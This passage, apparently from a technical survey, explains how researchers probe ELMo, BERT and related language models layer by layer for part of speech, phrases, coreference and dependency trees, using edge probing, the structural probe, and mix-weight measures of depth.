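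Scores also depend on how the span vector is built. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, compared six ways of building one, using eight pretrained Transformers. Vectors built from the ends of a span worked best for constituents, while vectors that pool all its words were better for coreference. With the encoders' weights fixed, the choice of span vector mattered more than the choice of encoder. Peters and colleagues' vector therefore suits phrases particularly well, which partly explains an F1 near 80. This affects the comparison between layers less, because every layer gets the same type of span vector.

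On this test, F1 changes with depth differently in each network. The LSTM scores highest at its first layer and drops four points at the second. The Transformer improves until layer 4, and the CNN climbs from 67.4 at layer 1 to 78.6 at layer 9. Mixing all the layers raises the Transformer's F1 to 82.8, 3.6 points above its best single layer and the highest score of any network. Mixing adds only 0.1 points for the LSTM and nothing for the CNN. Different layers of the Transformer thus seem to hold complementary information about phrases, whereas the LSTM's upper layers add almost nothing to its first.

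### Pronouns

The claim about semantics in the upper layers rests on one experiment, which tested coreference. Peters and colleagues reasoned that a pronoun's vector should be similar to the vector of the noun it refers to, because a writer can often replace one with the other. They took 904 sentences from OntoNotes, an annotated corpus, each with a third-person pronoun and its antecedent, the earlier expression that the pronoun refers to. The method uses cosine similarity and trains no classifier. For "it" in "The critic praised the play because it surprised her", it works as follows:

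1. Find the smallest phrase of more than one word that contains the pronoun. Here that is "it surprised her".
2. Average the vectors of the words in that phrase, and subtract the average from the pronoun's vector. If $p$ is the pronoun's position and $C$ the set of positions in the phrase, the adjusted vector at layer $j$ is

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}_{p,j}=\mathbf h_{p,j}-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf h_{i,j}.$$

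3. Consider only the nouns before the pronoun that match it in number, here "critic" and "play", and choose the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with $\tilde{\mathbf h}_{p,j}$.

An answer counts as correct if it is the main noun of the pronoun's antecedent. The best layer's accuracy was 52.0% for the LSTM, 56.7% for the Transformer and 52.4% for the CNN, compared with 64% for a dedicated coreference system. Always choosing the nearest earlier noun gives 27%, and always choosing the first noun in the sentence gives 35%. Skipping nouns that don't match the pronoun in number raises these figures to 41% and 47%.

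The biLM method also skips nouns that don't match the pronoun in number, so the fair baseline is 47%, and the best layers beat it by only 5 to 10 points. The LSTM's first two layers and the CNN's first five fall below it. But when Peters and colleagues allowed nouns of either number, the two simple rules lost 12 to 14 points, while the biLMs lost only 2 or 3. So a pronoun's vector tends to be more similar to nouns that match it in number. This is impressive for a network trained only on word prediction, but number agreement is a matter of grammar, and it may account for part of what looks like information about reference.

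The subtraction in step 2 makes the layers harder to compare. Peters and colleagues included it because local syntax dominates the vectors, and removing that syntax improved accuracy. Accuracy could therefore rise with depth because the upper layers encode more about the antecedent, or because they contain less local syntax to interfere. The word-sense test on ELMo had the same weakness. The paper does not report scores for each layer without the subtraction, which would help separate the two explanations.

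Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, called this test limited and extended it to 45,665 pronouns, with antecedents up to 60 tokens back. They used an LSTM and a Transformer trained on the same text. With plain cosine similarity at the last hidden layer, accuracy was 41.7% for the LSTM and 48.5% for the Transformer, below the 61.3% scored by choosing an earlier occurrence of the same pronoun. A small classifier trained on only about 5,000 pronouns raised accuracy to 64.8% for the LSTM and 75.9% for the Transformer. Both networks therefore encoded information about antecedents that was easy to extract but had little influence on cosine similarity.

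Much of that success depended on grammar. The Transformer's accuracy was 81.8% when no other pronoun in the window referred to a different entity, but 48.6% when one did and had the same gender. Picking a pronoun from the window at random would have been right only 15.7% of the time in those harder cases, so the vectors contain some information about what pronouns refer to. Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that language models learn grammatical constraints on pronouns much better than reference itself. They tested only one layer, so their results provide no evidence about the order of the layers.

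Two other studies offer similar evidence. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) reports that BERT's vectors for pronouns encode the antecedent more strongly than another noun in the sentence. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020) examines verbs that make either the subject or the object the more likely referent of a later pronoun. When both nouns had the same gender, the verb made no measurable difference to an LSTM's vectors. In the largest GPT-2, it had a small effect from layer 15 to layer 47, and only for pronouns that referred to the subject. This fits the idea that reference appears in later layers than grammar, but the effect is weak and absent from the LSTM.

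Transformers also have an advantage on this task that size can't easily explain. The Transformer that Sorodoc and colleagues tested was larger than their LSTM and better at prediction, but the one in Peters and colleagues' comparison led the 4-layer LSTM by 4.7 points despite being far smaller and slightly worse at prediction. One likely reason is that Transformers have direct access to distant words. Sorodoc and colleagues found that a pronoun's vector was most similar to that of the word immediately before it 27.8% of the time in the LSTM, but only 16.4% of the time in the Transformer.

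### What the three families share

| Test | Network | Layer 1 | Best layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, accuracy | LSTM, 4 layers | 97.36 | 97.36 (layer 1) | 96.58 |
| | Transformer, 6 layers | 97.30 | 97.35 (layer 2) | 96.82 |
| | Gated CNN, 16 layers | 97.09 | 97.19 (layer 3) | 96.43 |
| Constituents, F1 | LSTM, 4 layers | 80.8 | 80.8 (layer 1) | 76.5 |
| | Transformer, 6 layers | 75.8 | 79.2 (layer 4) | 76.1 |
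| | Gated CNN, 16 layers | 67.4 | 78.6 (layer 9) | 75.7 |
| Coreference, accuracy | LSTM, 4 layers | 46.5 | 52.0 (layer 4) | 52.0 |
| | Transformer, 6 layers | 47.8 | 56.7 (layer 4) | 51.5 |
| | Gated CNN, 16 layers | 41.5 | 52.4 (layer 12) | 51.6 |

In all three families, part of speech is easiest to recover in the lowest third of the network, and coreference in the upper half. Phrases are easiest to recover at the very bottom of the LSTM, just over halfway up the CNN and two thirds of the way up the Transformer. The claim that the lower layers encode syntax is therefore accurate for parts of speech in every network, but for phrases only in the LSTM.

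Peters and colleagues allow ties in the order they claim, and the order holds in all three networks only because of this. Phrases share their best layer with part of speech in the LSTM and with coreference in the Transformer. Only the CNN has a separate best layer for each of the three, in the predicted order. Even with ties allowed, this much agreement would be unlikely by chance. If the best layer for each test were random, the order would hold in all three networks only about once in 60 tries.

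The layer at which each encoder's coreference score peaks is uncertain, because with 904 sentences each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The CNN's scores from layer 11 upwards are all within about two points of each other, so layer 12 does not stand out. The increase from the bottom layer is more certain, at 5.5 points for the LSTM, 8.9 for the Transformer and 10.9 for the CNN.

The order in which scores peak across the CNN's layers follows partly from its architecture. Each layer applies a filter four words wide, so in each direction layer 1 covers three neighbouring words and layer 9 covers 27. The lowest layers can't use distant words, so scores for phrases and pronouns could hardly have peaked there, whatever the training objective. In the LSTM and the Transformer, even the first layer can draw on the whole sentence. Phrase scores in the LSTM do peak at layer 1, but coreference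 scores still improve towards the top. The late peak for coreference in these two networks is therefore better evidence of a learned pattern than the order of peaks in the CNN.

Peters and colleagues claim that the topmost layers specialise in prediction. Their evidence is that linguistic scores decline near the top and that the layer weights their task systems learned are largest below the top layer. Neither finding measures what a layer contributes to prediction. The LSTM is also a partial exception, since its top layer is its best for coreference.

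*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) compares the vectors of different networks directly, without linguistic labels. It covers the same 4-layer LSTM and Transformer biLMs, along with GPT, BERT and others, but not the CNN. Different architectures had fairly similar vectors as a whole, though their individual neurons behaved differently. Lower layers were more alike across networks than higher ones, which Wu and colleagues attribute to their being closer to the input, which is the same for every network. The Transformer biLM resembled the LSTM biLMs and GPT more than it resembled BERT, so the training objective seems to matter as well as the architecture.

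This supports a limited version of "independent of architecture", in which networks with different designs have similar representations, especially near the input. But the similarity near the input may have little to do with learning. Wu and colleagues also found that the bottom layers of trained networks resemble many layers of untrained ones, perhaps because an untrained network passes its input upwards with little processing.

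Later work on larger models suggests that architecture affects how representations change across layers. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, compared 21 pretrained models, including state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network. They measured the diversity of a text's token vectors at each layer, meaning how many different directions the vectors spread over. On average, Transformers kept 87% of their peak diversity at the output, while state-space models kept 55%. With random weights instead of trained ones, the Transformers had the less diverse output. Diversity across layers therefore depends on architecture and training together, but it is a geometric property and does not measure grammar or meaning. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that intermediate layers in both families can provide excellent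 representations for other tasks.

Even two Transformers of the same size can differ sharply in how probe accuracy changes across layers. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) applied linear probes to Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. In Llama, accuracy rose through the early and middle layers and then levelled off. In Gemma, it was highest at the input layer and fell to chance at the last. Two small models are not enough to establish a general rule.

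The order in which properties peak across layers can stay the same despite such differences, even if the exact layers change. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten Transformers for 58 properties that psychologists use to describe words. The layer at which a property was easiest to recover depended strongly on how they extracted the vectors, but across models and methods, lexical properties tended to peak earlier than properties connected with experience and emotion.

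## Relations between words: edge probing and the structural probe

A part-of-speech tag belongs to a single word, but much of a sentence's structure consists of relations between words. "John pushed Mary" and "Mary pushed John" contain the same words with the same parts of speech, and differ only in who pushes whom. Researchers introduced two methods in 2019 to look for such relations in contextual vectors. *What do you learn from context?* introduced edge probing, which tests whether a classifier can name the relation between two expressions in a sentence from their vectors. The structural probe tests whether the distances between a sentence's vectors reproduce its whole dependency tree.

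### How edge probing works

Linguists often draw a relation as a labelled line, or edge, between two expressions. Tenney and colleagues describe each edge by a set of labels and two spans, each made up of one or more consecutive words. Tasks about a single expression, such as part of speech or named entities, use only one span. The annotated corpus supplies the spans and the probe only labels them, so its scores can't be compared with those of a full parser, which must also find the spans.

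Their example is a semantic role in the sentence "I eat strawberry ice cream". The first span is the verb "eat" and the second is "strawberry ice cream". The possible labels include A0, which here means the one who eats, and A1, the thing eaten. The correct label is A1, and the probe predicts it as follows:

1. Run the whole sentence through the frozen encoder and combine the layers with a scalar mix. ELMo gives 1,024 numbers for each of the five words.
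2. Ignore the vector for "I", which is in neither span. Project the other vectors down to 256 numbers each, using one learned matrix for the verb and another for the phrase.
3. Pool each span into a single vector. For "strawberry ice cream", the probe computes a score for each of the three words, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If $\mathbf e_i$ is the projected vector of word $i$ and $\mathbf w$ a learned vector, the result is

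$$\mathbf r=\sum_{i\in\text{span}}a_i\,\mathbf e_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf e_i)}{\sum_{m\in\text{span}}\exp(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf e_m)}.$$

4. Join the two span vectors and pass them to a two-layer classifier, which outputs a separate probability for every label. Training pushes the probability of A1 towards 1 and the others towards 0.

The probe pools only the vectors inside the two spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. The method therefore tests whether the vectors encode context. Suppose the spans are "pushed" and "John". With context-free vectors, the probe's input is identical for "John pushed Mary" and "Mary pushed John", so it must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. With contextual vectors, it can get both right, but only if the encoder has added information about John's role in the event.

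Tenney and colleagues score every task with binary F1, treating each label on each edge as a separate yes-or-no decision. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that receive a "yes". F1 combines the two over the whole test set.

This probe is more powerful than the linear classifiers in the earlier studies. For ELMo, its two projection matrices alone contain more than 500,000 weights. The informative result is therefore the difference in score between full ELMo and the lexical baseline, which here is ELMo's layer 0.

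### What context adds

The table shows that difference as a gain in F1 points and, in the last column, as that gain divided by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score of 100.

| Task | Layer 0 only | Full ELMo | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
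| Named entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Semantic roles, core | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% |
| Semantic roles, non-core | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 36% |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
| Proto-roles, first set (SPR1) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Proto-roles, second set (SPR2) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Coreference, Winograd | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | none |
| Relation classification | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

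The tasks rank differently by points gained than by share of errors removed. Context adds only 6.3 points for part of speech, the seventh-largest gain of the eleven rows. But the words alone already give 90.4, so context removes about two thirds of the remaining errors, the third-largest share. Relation classification gains the most points but ranks lower by share of errors removed, because about half of its errors remain.

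On either measure, context helps more with syntax than with most of the semantic tasks. Tenney and colleagues conclude that these encoders represent syntax better than higher-level semantics. The clearest evidence comes from comparing core and non-core roles, since both are tested with the same sentences and the same probe. Core roles are the main participants in an event, such as the eater and the food, and they correspond closely to grammatical subjects and objects. Non-core roles include purpose, cause and negation. From the words alone, the probe does about equally well on both, but context adds 19.0 points for core roles and only 8.8 for non-core roles. Much of ELMo's success on this semantic task may therefore come from syntactic information.

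The other comparisons are harder to interpret because the datasets differ so much in size. The probe trains on about 1.9 million constituents but only 4,900 verb–participant pairs from SPR2 and 1,800 pairs from the Winograd set. A probe trained on so few examples might miss information that the vectors contain. But small datasets can't be the whole explanation, since relation classification has only 6,900 training examples and gains the most points.

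The Winograd set contains sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy." Grammar allows "they" to refer to either noun, so choosing correctly requires some understanding of who would want what. Half of the pairs are true and half false, and both the baseline and the full encoder score only a little above 50. The full encoder scores 0.8 points below the baseline, which is within the margin of error of about 3. ELMo doesn't measurably improve the probe here, though it removes a third of the errors on ordinary coreference in OntoNotes.

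Relation classification seems unusual among semantic tasks because context helps a lot. Full ELMo scores 22 points above the lexical baseline, but most of that gain requires knowing only which words are in the sentence, not how they fit together. Many relations are obvious from a single word elsewhere in the sentence. For example, "caused" suggests a cause and its effect. Tenney and colleagues tested this by adding a bag of words, which lists the words in the sentence without their order, to the lexical baseline. This recovered more than 70% of the gain from full ELMo.

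Tenney and colleagues also probed CoVe, GPT and BERT. Across the tasks, CoVe averaged 78.1, ELMo and GPT both averaged 84.4, and the 24-layer BERT averaged 87.3. BERT's biggest clear improvement over ELMo was 7.4 points on OntoNotes coreference, so the encoders were not all equally weak on reference. On the Winograd set, BERT averaged 61.4, but individual runs ranged from the mid-50s to the high 60s.

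### Architecture, neighbouring words and distance

The random encoder, whose untrained weights are orthonormal matrices, shows how much of this gain comes from training. A square orthonormal matrix rotates a vector without changing its length, so it scrambles information without destroying it. Tenney and colleagues found that this encoder clearly beat the lexical baseline, so the architecture contributes some of the gain, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's overall improvement.

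Another control tests how much of the gain depends only on immediate neighbours. The probe again uses layer 0 vectors, but adds a small convolutional network that covers a window around each word. Averaged over the tasks, a window of one word on each side closes 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and two words on each side close 79%. The two-word window matches full ELMo on constituents and reaches 80% to 90% of its performance on part of speech, dependencies and core roles. ELMo's advantage is larger on coreference, non-core roles and proto-roles.

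One control attributes over 70% of the gain to training, and the other attributes 72% to adjacent words. Both can be true, because training may largely teach ELMo to store useful information about adjacent words. The convolutional network's success with a window of nearby words doesn't show how ELMo works, since the network learns from the task's labels which neighbours matter, while ELMo's weights stay frozen. It mainly shows that many of these labels are easy to predict from nearby words.

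Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested whether a word's ELMo vector encodes the words next to it. They trained a classifier with one small hidden layer to predict the next or previous word from a single vector, out of a vocabulary of about 8,300.

| ELMo layer | Previous word | Next word | Two words away | Three words away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
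| Layer 0 | 11.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Layer 1 | 43.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Layer 2 | 34.9% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 10.1% |

An edge probe could therefore learn to recognise dependencies from neighbouring words stored in the vectors, even if the vectors encoded no syntax. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that comparison with the random encoder can't rule this out. A random network also mixes neighbouring words into each vector, but a trained one may preserve them in a form that is easier to read. Neighbouring words are also easier to recover from layer 1 than from layer 2 at every distance, so a probe that relied on them would predict local grammar better from layer 1.

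Long dependencies are harder to explain this way. Tenney and colleagues sorted the dependencies by the number of words between the two ends. Full ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower when eight words separated the ends than when the ends were adjacent, while the scores of the window networks and the random encoder fell rapidly with distance. If the probe on ELMo used only the words next to each end, the scores for a window of two words on each side should have declined about as little. ELMo's vectors must therefore include some information from farther away that helps identify the relation, although the experiment doesn't show what form that information takes.

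The probe received a scalar mix of all three ELMo layers, so these results show which information is present but not which layer holds it. The study's best evidence about depth is indirect and comes from GPT and BERT, where mixing all the layers gave average scores 1 to 3 points higher than joining the top layer to the context-free vectors. Some useful information is therefore easier to get from the layers in between. A follow-up study investigated further by applying edge probing to BERT one layer at a time.

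### Trees as distances

In edge probing, the probe is always given the right pair of words, whereas a parser has to find the pairs itself and make sure they connect all the words of a sentence into one tree. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether contextual vectors contain enough information to recover the shape of that tree, ignoring the names of the relations.

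The structural probe is based on the distance between two words in a tree, which is the number of edges on the path between them. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food." "Store" is next to "was", but it was the chef who was out of food. In the dependency tree, "chef" is one edge from "was" and "store" is four edges away. Information about this structure can help a language model predict words, because both the form of the verb and the words likely to follow it depend on "chef".

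If the model's vectors encoded the tree geometrically, "chef" and "was" would be close together and "store" would be farther from "was". But a word's vector also encodes spelling, meaning and much else, and these affect the ordinary distance between vectors. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for a linear map, a matrix $B$, that keeps the part of the vector related to the tree. For words $i$ and $j$ with vectors $\mathbf h_i$ and $\mathbf h_j$, the probe's squared distance is

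$$d_B(\mathbf h_i,\mathbf h_j)^2=\big(B(\mathbf h_i-\mathbf h_j)\big)^{\!\top}\big(B(\mathbf h_i-\mathbf h_j)\big)=\lVert B\mathbf h_i-B\mathbf h_j\rVert^2.$$

This is the usual squared distance between two points after $B$ has moved them. Training adjusts $B$ until the squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances in a corpus of parsed sentences:

$$\min_B\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(i,j)-d_B(\mathbf h_i,\mathbf h_j)^2\,\Big|.$$

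Here $s$ runs over the training sentences, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence, and $d_T(i,j)$ is the number of edges between words $i$ and $j$ in that sentence's tree. Dividing by $|s|^2$ keeps long sentences from dominating, since they have many more pairs of words. The probe uses the same matrix for every sentence, so its map can't be adjusted to fit a particular tree.

A four-word sentence, "She praised the play", shows what a perfect result would look like. "Praised" is the root, "she" and "play" depend on it, and "the" depends on "play". The tree distances are:

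| | She | praised | the | play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **praised** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **the** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **play** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, give a simple recipe for placing any tree in space so that squared distances match exactly. Put the root at the origin, then follow each edge with a step of length 1 in a new direction, perpendicular to all the others. For the example, this gives

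$$\text{praised}=(0,0,0),\quad \text{She}=(1,0,0),\quad \text{play}=(0,1,0),\quad \text{the}=(0,1,1).$$

Going from "She" to "the" takes three perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance is $1^2+1^2+1^2=3$, which matches the table. The other five pairs work the same way.

The recipe also explains why Hewitt and Manning got better results with squared distances than with plain ones. Suppose the sentence continued with "loudly", which also depends on "praised". With plain distances, "she", "play" and "loudly" would each have to be 1 away from "praised" and 2 away from each other. Two points can do that only if they are on opposite sides of "praised", and three points can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, "loudly" takes a fourth perpendicular direction. Coenen and colleagues prove that, with squared distances, every tree with $n$ words fits exactly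 into $n-1$ dimensions.

Real predictions are never exact, so the last step turns them into a tree. An algorithm finds the minimum spanning tree, which links all the words without loops and with the smallest possible total predicted distance. Suppose the predictions are 0.7 for "the" and "play", 1.2 for "she" and "praised", 1.4 for "praised" and "play", and at least 1.8 for every other pair. The three shortest links then form the correct tree, even though every number is off. If the prediction for "praised" and "the" had been 1.3, the algorithm would have linked those two words instead of "praised" and "play", and two of the three edges would be correct.

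The percentage of correct edges is the undirected unlabeled attachment score, or UUAS. Hewitt and Manning also report the rank correlation between true and predicted distances over all pairs of words, including pairs not joined by an edge.

These distances don't show which end of an edge depends on the other. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix so that the squared length of each word's transformed vector predicts the word's depth, which is the number of edges between it and the root. In the example, the squared lengths are 0 for "praised", 1 for "she" and "play", and 2 for "the", which match their depths. The word with the smallest predicted depth should be the root.

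### How much of the tree the vectors contain

Hewitt and Manning used *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank and an ELMo model trained on 5.5 billion words. They compared it with BERT and with four baselines that should be unable to parse:

| Vectors | Correct edges (UUAS), % | Correlation of distances | Root found, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
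| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Layer 0, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Layer 0 plus a random LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT with 12 layers, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT with 24 layers, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT with 24 layers, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

ELMo's layer 0 does much worse than a baseline that links each word to the next, as expected from vectors without context or word order. If "the" occurs twice in a sentence, both copies have the same layer 0 vector, so their predicted distance is zero and the algorithm links them to each other. Layer 0 still finds the root more than half the time, probably because the root is usually a verb, and verbs are often recognisable from their form.

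The low score for layer 0 also shows that the probe can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors. The random LSTM layer is a harder test because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first contextual layer but no training. It scores 33 points above layer 0, and ELMo's trained layer 1 scores another 17.2 above that. Most of the 33 points only make up for layer 0's lack of word order, so they don't show that the architecture contributes about twice as much as training, which would be the opposite of the edge-probing result. Hewitt and Manning found that the random layer's trees were mostly chains of adjacent words with a few simple changes. Compared with the plain chain, the random layer adds 10.9 points and training adds a further 17.2.

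Training on word prediction makes dependency trees much easier to recover than they are from an untrained network. But the abstract's statement that "entire syntax trees" are embedded in the vectors is stronger than the scores support. At 77% accuracy, about four of the 19 edges in a 20-word sentence would be wrong. The approximation also varies across types of dependency. Coenen and colleagues measured the squared length of the edges in layer 16 of the larger BERT. An exact fit would give every edge a squared length of 1, but the averages for different types ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. They suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that ordinary dependency trees lack, though the differences could also reflect how well one linear map can fit each relation.

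Hewitt's essay applies the probe for BERT's layer 16 to four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted trees contain errors that no parser would make, such as linking "the" directly to a verb, but the subject and verb are still close together in all four. Four chosen sentences can't show how often this happens.

The information the probe uses takes up a small part of the vector. ELMo represents each word with 1,024 numbers, but when Hewitt and Manning trained versions of the probe that map each vector to fewer dimensions, they found no further improvement beyond 64 or 128. The same was true for both sizes of BERT. The rest of the vector is therefore available for other information, which helps explain how a single layer can do well on both syntactic and semantic tasks.

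The score also depends on how the probe is trained. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the same distance formula and number of weights but trained $B$ like a conventional parser. Their training penalises the probe only when its minimum spanning tree differs from the correct tree, so the probe only has to place linked words near each other and all others far apart. On the last layer of a multilingual BERT, this raised UUAS in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the original structural probe had a higher correlation of distances in all nine. UUAS is therefore more useful for comparing networks or layers under one fixed method, as Hewitt and Manning do with their baselines, and does not measure how much syntax a network contains.

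It is also unclear whether the probe relies on grammar or on meaning. In "She praised the play", a probe could link "praised" and "play" because people praise plays. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences that kept the grammar but replaced many of the real words with invented ones. For the parser-style probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), though BERT still beat a baseline of static vectors with position information by 20.4 points. The loss was more serious for the structural probe, with which BERT kept only about half of its lead over a baseline that always predicts the most typical tree for the sentence's length, and GPT-2 fell below the baselines.

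Some of this loss may have occurred because the probes weren't trained on invented words. But the loss does show that probes trained on ordinary sentences use meaning as well as grammar. Part of the 77% for ELMo may therefore depend on meaning too, although Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't test ELMo. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as unclear whether such probes detect abstract syntax or rely on other statistical cues.

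A probe's score also depends partly on the grammar used to annotate the sentences. In "the critic from Boston", the annotation scheme Universal Dependencies links both "critic" and "from" directly to "Boston". A rival scheme, which stays closer to the surface of the sentence, links "critic" to "from" and "from" to "Boston". Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, fitted the structural probe to both schemes in 13 languages. ELMo and BERT matched Universal Dependencies better in most of them, by up to about 4 points on average for BERT, though the rival scheme tended to fit better in Basque and Turkish. A parser trained directly on the two schemes learned them equally well, so the difference isn't just that one is easier to learn. The vectors apparently fit some descriptions of a sentence's structure better than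 others.

The same study does not fully support the claim that ELMo encodes syntax mainly in its first contextual layer. Hewitt and Manning used layer 1 for their main ELMo result and, like Peters and colleagues, reported a clear difference in syntactic information between layers. Across the 13 languages, however, Kulmizev and colleagues got their best single-layer ELMo results from layer 2, with up to 65% of words attached correctly (in Hindi). Their models were trained on only 20 million words per language, less than a hundredth of the text used to train Hewitt and Manning's ELMo, and their score also requires the correct direction for each edge. Either difference could have changed which layer did best. For both ELMo and BERT, a weighted average of all the layers usually did better than any single layer, so dependency information was spread over several layers.

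## Placing a linguistic task at a depth

If several layers hold information about dependencies, finding the layer where a probe scores highest is only one way to locate it. Another is to examine the learned weights of a scalar mix, which show the layers a system draws on most. In the biLMs that Peters and colleagues compared, these weights were largest below the top layer. The two methods agreed for constituency parsing, with the largest weight at or near the layer where the linear parser scored highest.

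For other tasks, the weights are a less clear guide to location. The systems for named entities and textual entailment relied heavily on layer 0 and the first contextual layer of the Transformer, probably because they mainly needed good word vectors. They had LSTM layers of their own and could compute much of the context themselves. Their weights are thus weak evidence that entailment, which depends on the meaning of two whole sentences, belongs at the bottom of the network. For semantic role labeling, Peters and colleagues had to regularise the weights to keep training stable, which left them almost equal. The weights therefore depend on the system that learns them as well as on the layers.

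### Three measures and how they disagree

The simplest measure is the best single layer. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used two others. Their "center of gravity" is the average layer number under the weights $s_j$ of a scalar mix:

$$\bar E_s=\sum_{j=0}^{L} j\,s_j.$$

Their other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. Probe $j$ receives a scalar mix of layers 0 to $j$ and reaches a score $C_j$ on held-out data. The gain from adding layer $j$, and the "expected layer" that summarises all the gains, are

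$$\Delta_j=C_j-C_{j-1},\qquad \bar E_\Delta=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j\,\Delta_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Delta_j}.$$

The expected layer is roughly the depth at which the probe first gets an example right. It leaves out examples that the probe solves at layer 0, from the words alone, and examples that it never solves.

The following numbers are invented. They describe one task on a network with three contextual layers above layer 0.

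| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a probe on this layer alone | 70 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Score with this layer and all layers below | 70 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Gain from adding this layer | – | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight in a mix of all layers | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best single layer is layer 3. The center of gravity is $0.2+2(0.5)+3(0.2)=1.8$, close to layer 2. The expected layer is $(15+2\cdot3+3\cdot2)/20=1.35$, closer to layer 1. All three results are correct because they measure different things. Most examples become solvable at layer 1, a probe with access to all the layers relies most on layer 2, and layer 3 is the best choice for anyone who can use only one layer.

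An average can also fall on a layer where nothing special happens. The larger BERT has 24 contextual layers, so equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a center of gravity of exactly 12, the same as putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from equal:

$$K(s)=\log(L+1)+\sum_{j=0}^{L}s_j\log s_j.$$

$K$ is 0 for equal weights and $\log(L+1)$ when a single layer has all the weight. In the invented example it is 0.17 out of a possible 1.39, so the task is only weakly tied to layer 2.

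Another weakness of mix weights is that they depend on the length of each layer's vectors. If every vector in layer 3 were twice as long, half the weight would give the same result. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the center of gravity would drop from 1.8 to about 1.67, even though the layer would contain the same information. Comparing two tasks on the same network partly avoids this problem, since the vectors have the same lengths for both. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) instead uses minimum description length, which measures how compactly someone could transmit the labels to a receiver who already has the vectors.

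### The pipeline in BERT

Language-processing software used to consist of separate programs run in a fixed sequence. A tagger found the parts of speech, a parser used them to build a tree, and later programs used the tree to find semantic roles or coreference. Tenney and colleagues tested whether the layers of BERT follow the same sequence. They applied edge probing to eight tasks: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relation classification.

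On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was generally the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Each task also appeared at about the same relative depth in both, so it came after more layers in the larger network. This suggests that a task's depth isn't simply the number of processing steps it requires, since fewer layers are enough in the smaller network.

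The two measures agree much less about absolute depth. In the 24-layer BERT, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the mix weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The largest weights tended to be at or just above the last layer that improved the score, especially when the weights were highly concentrated. A statement such as "BERT does parsing in layer 5" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified, even though both measures may put the tasks in the same order.

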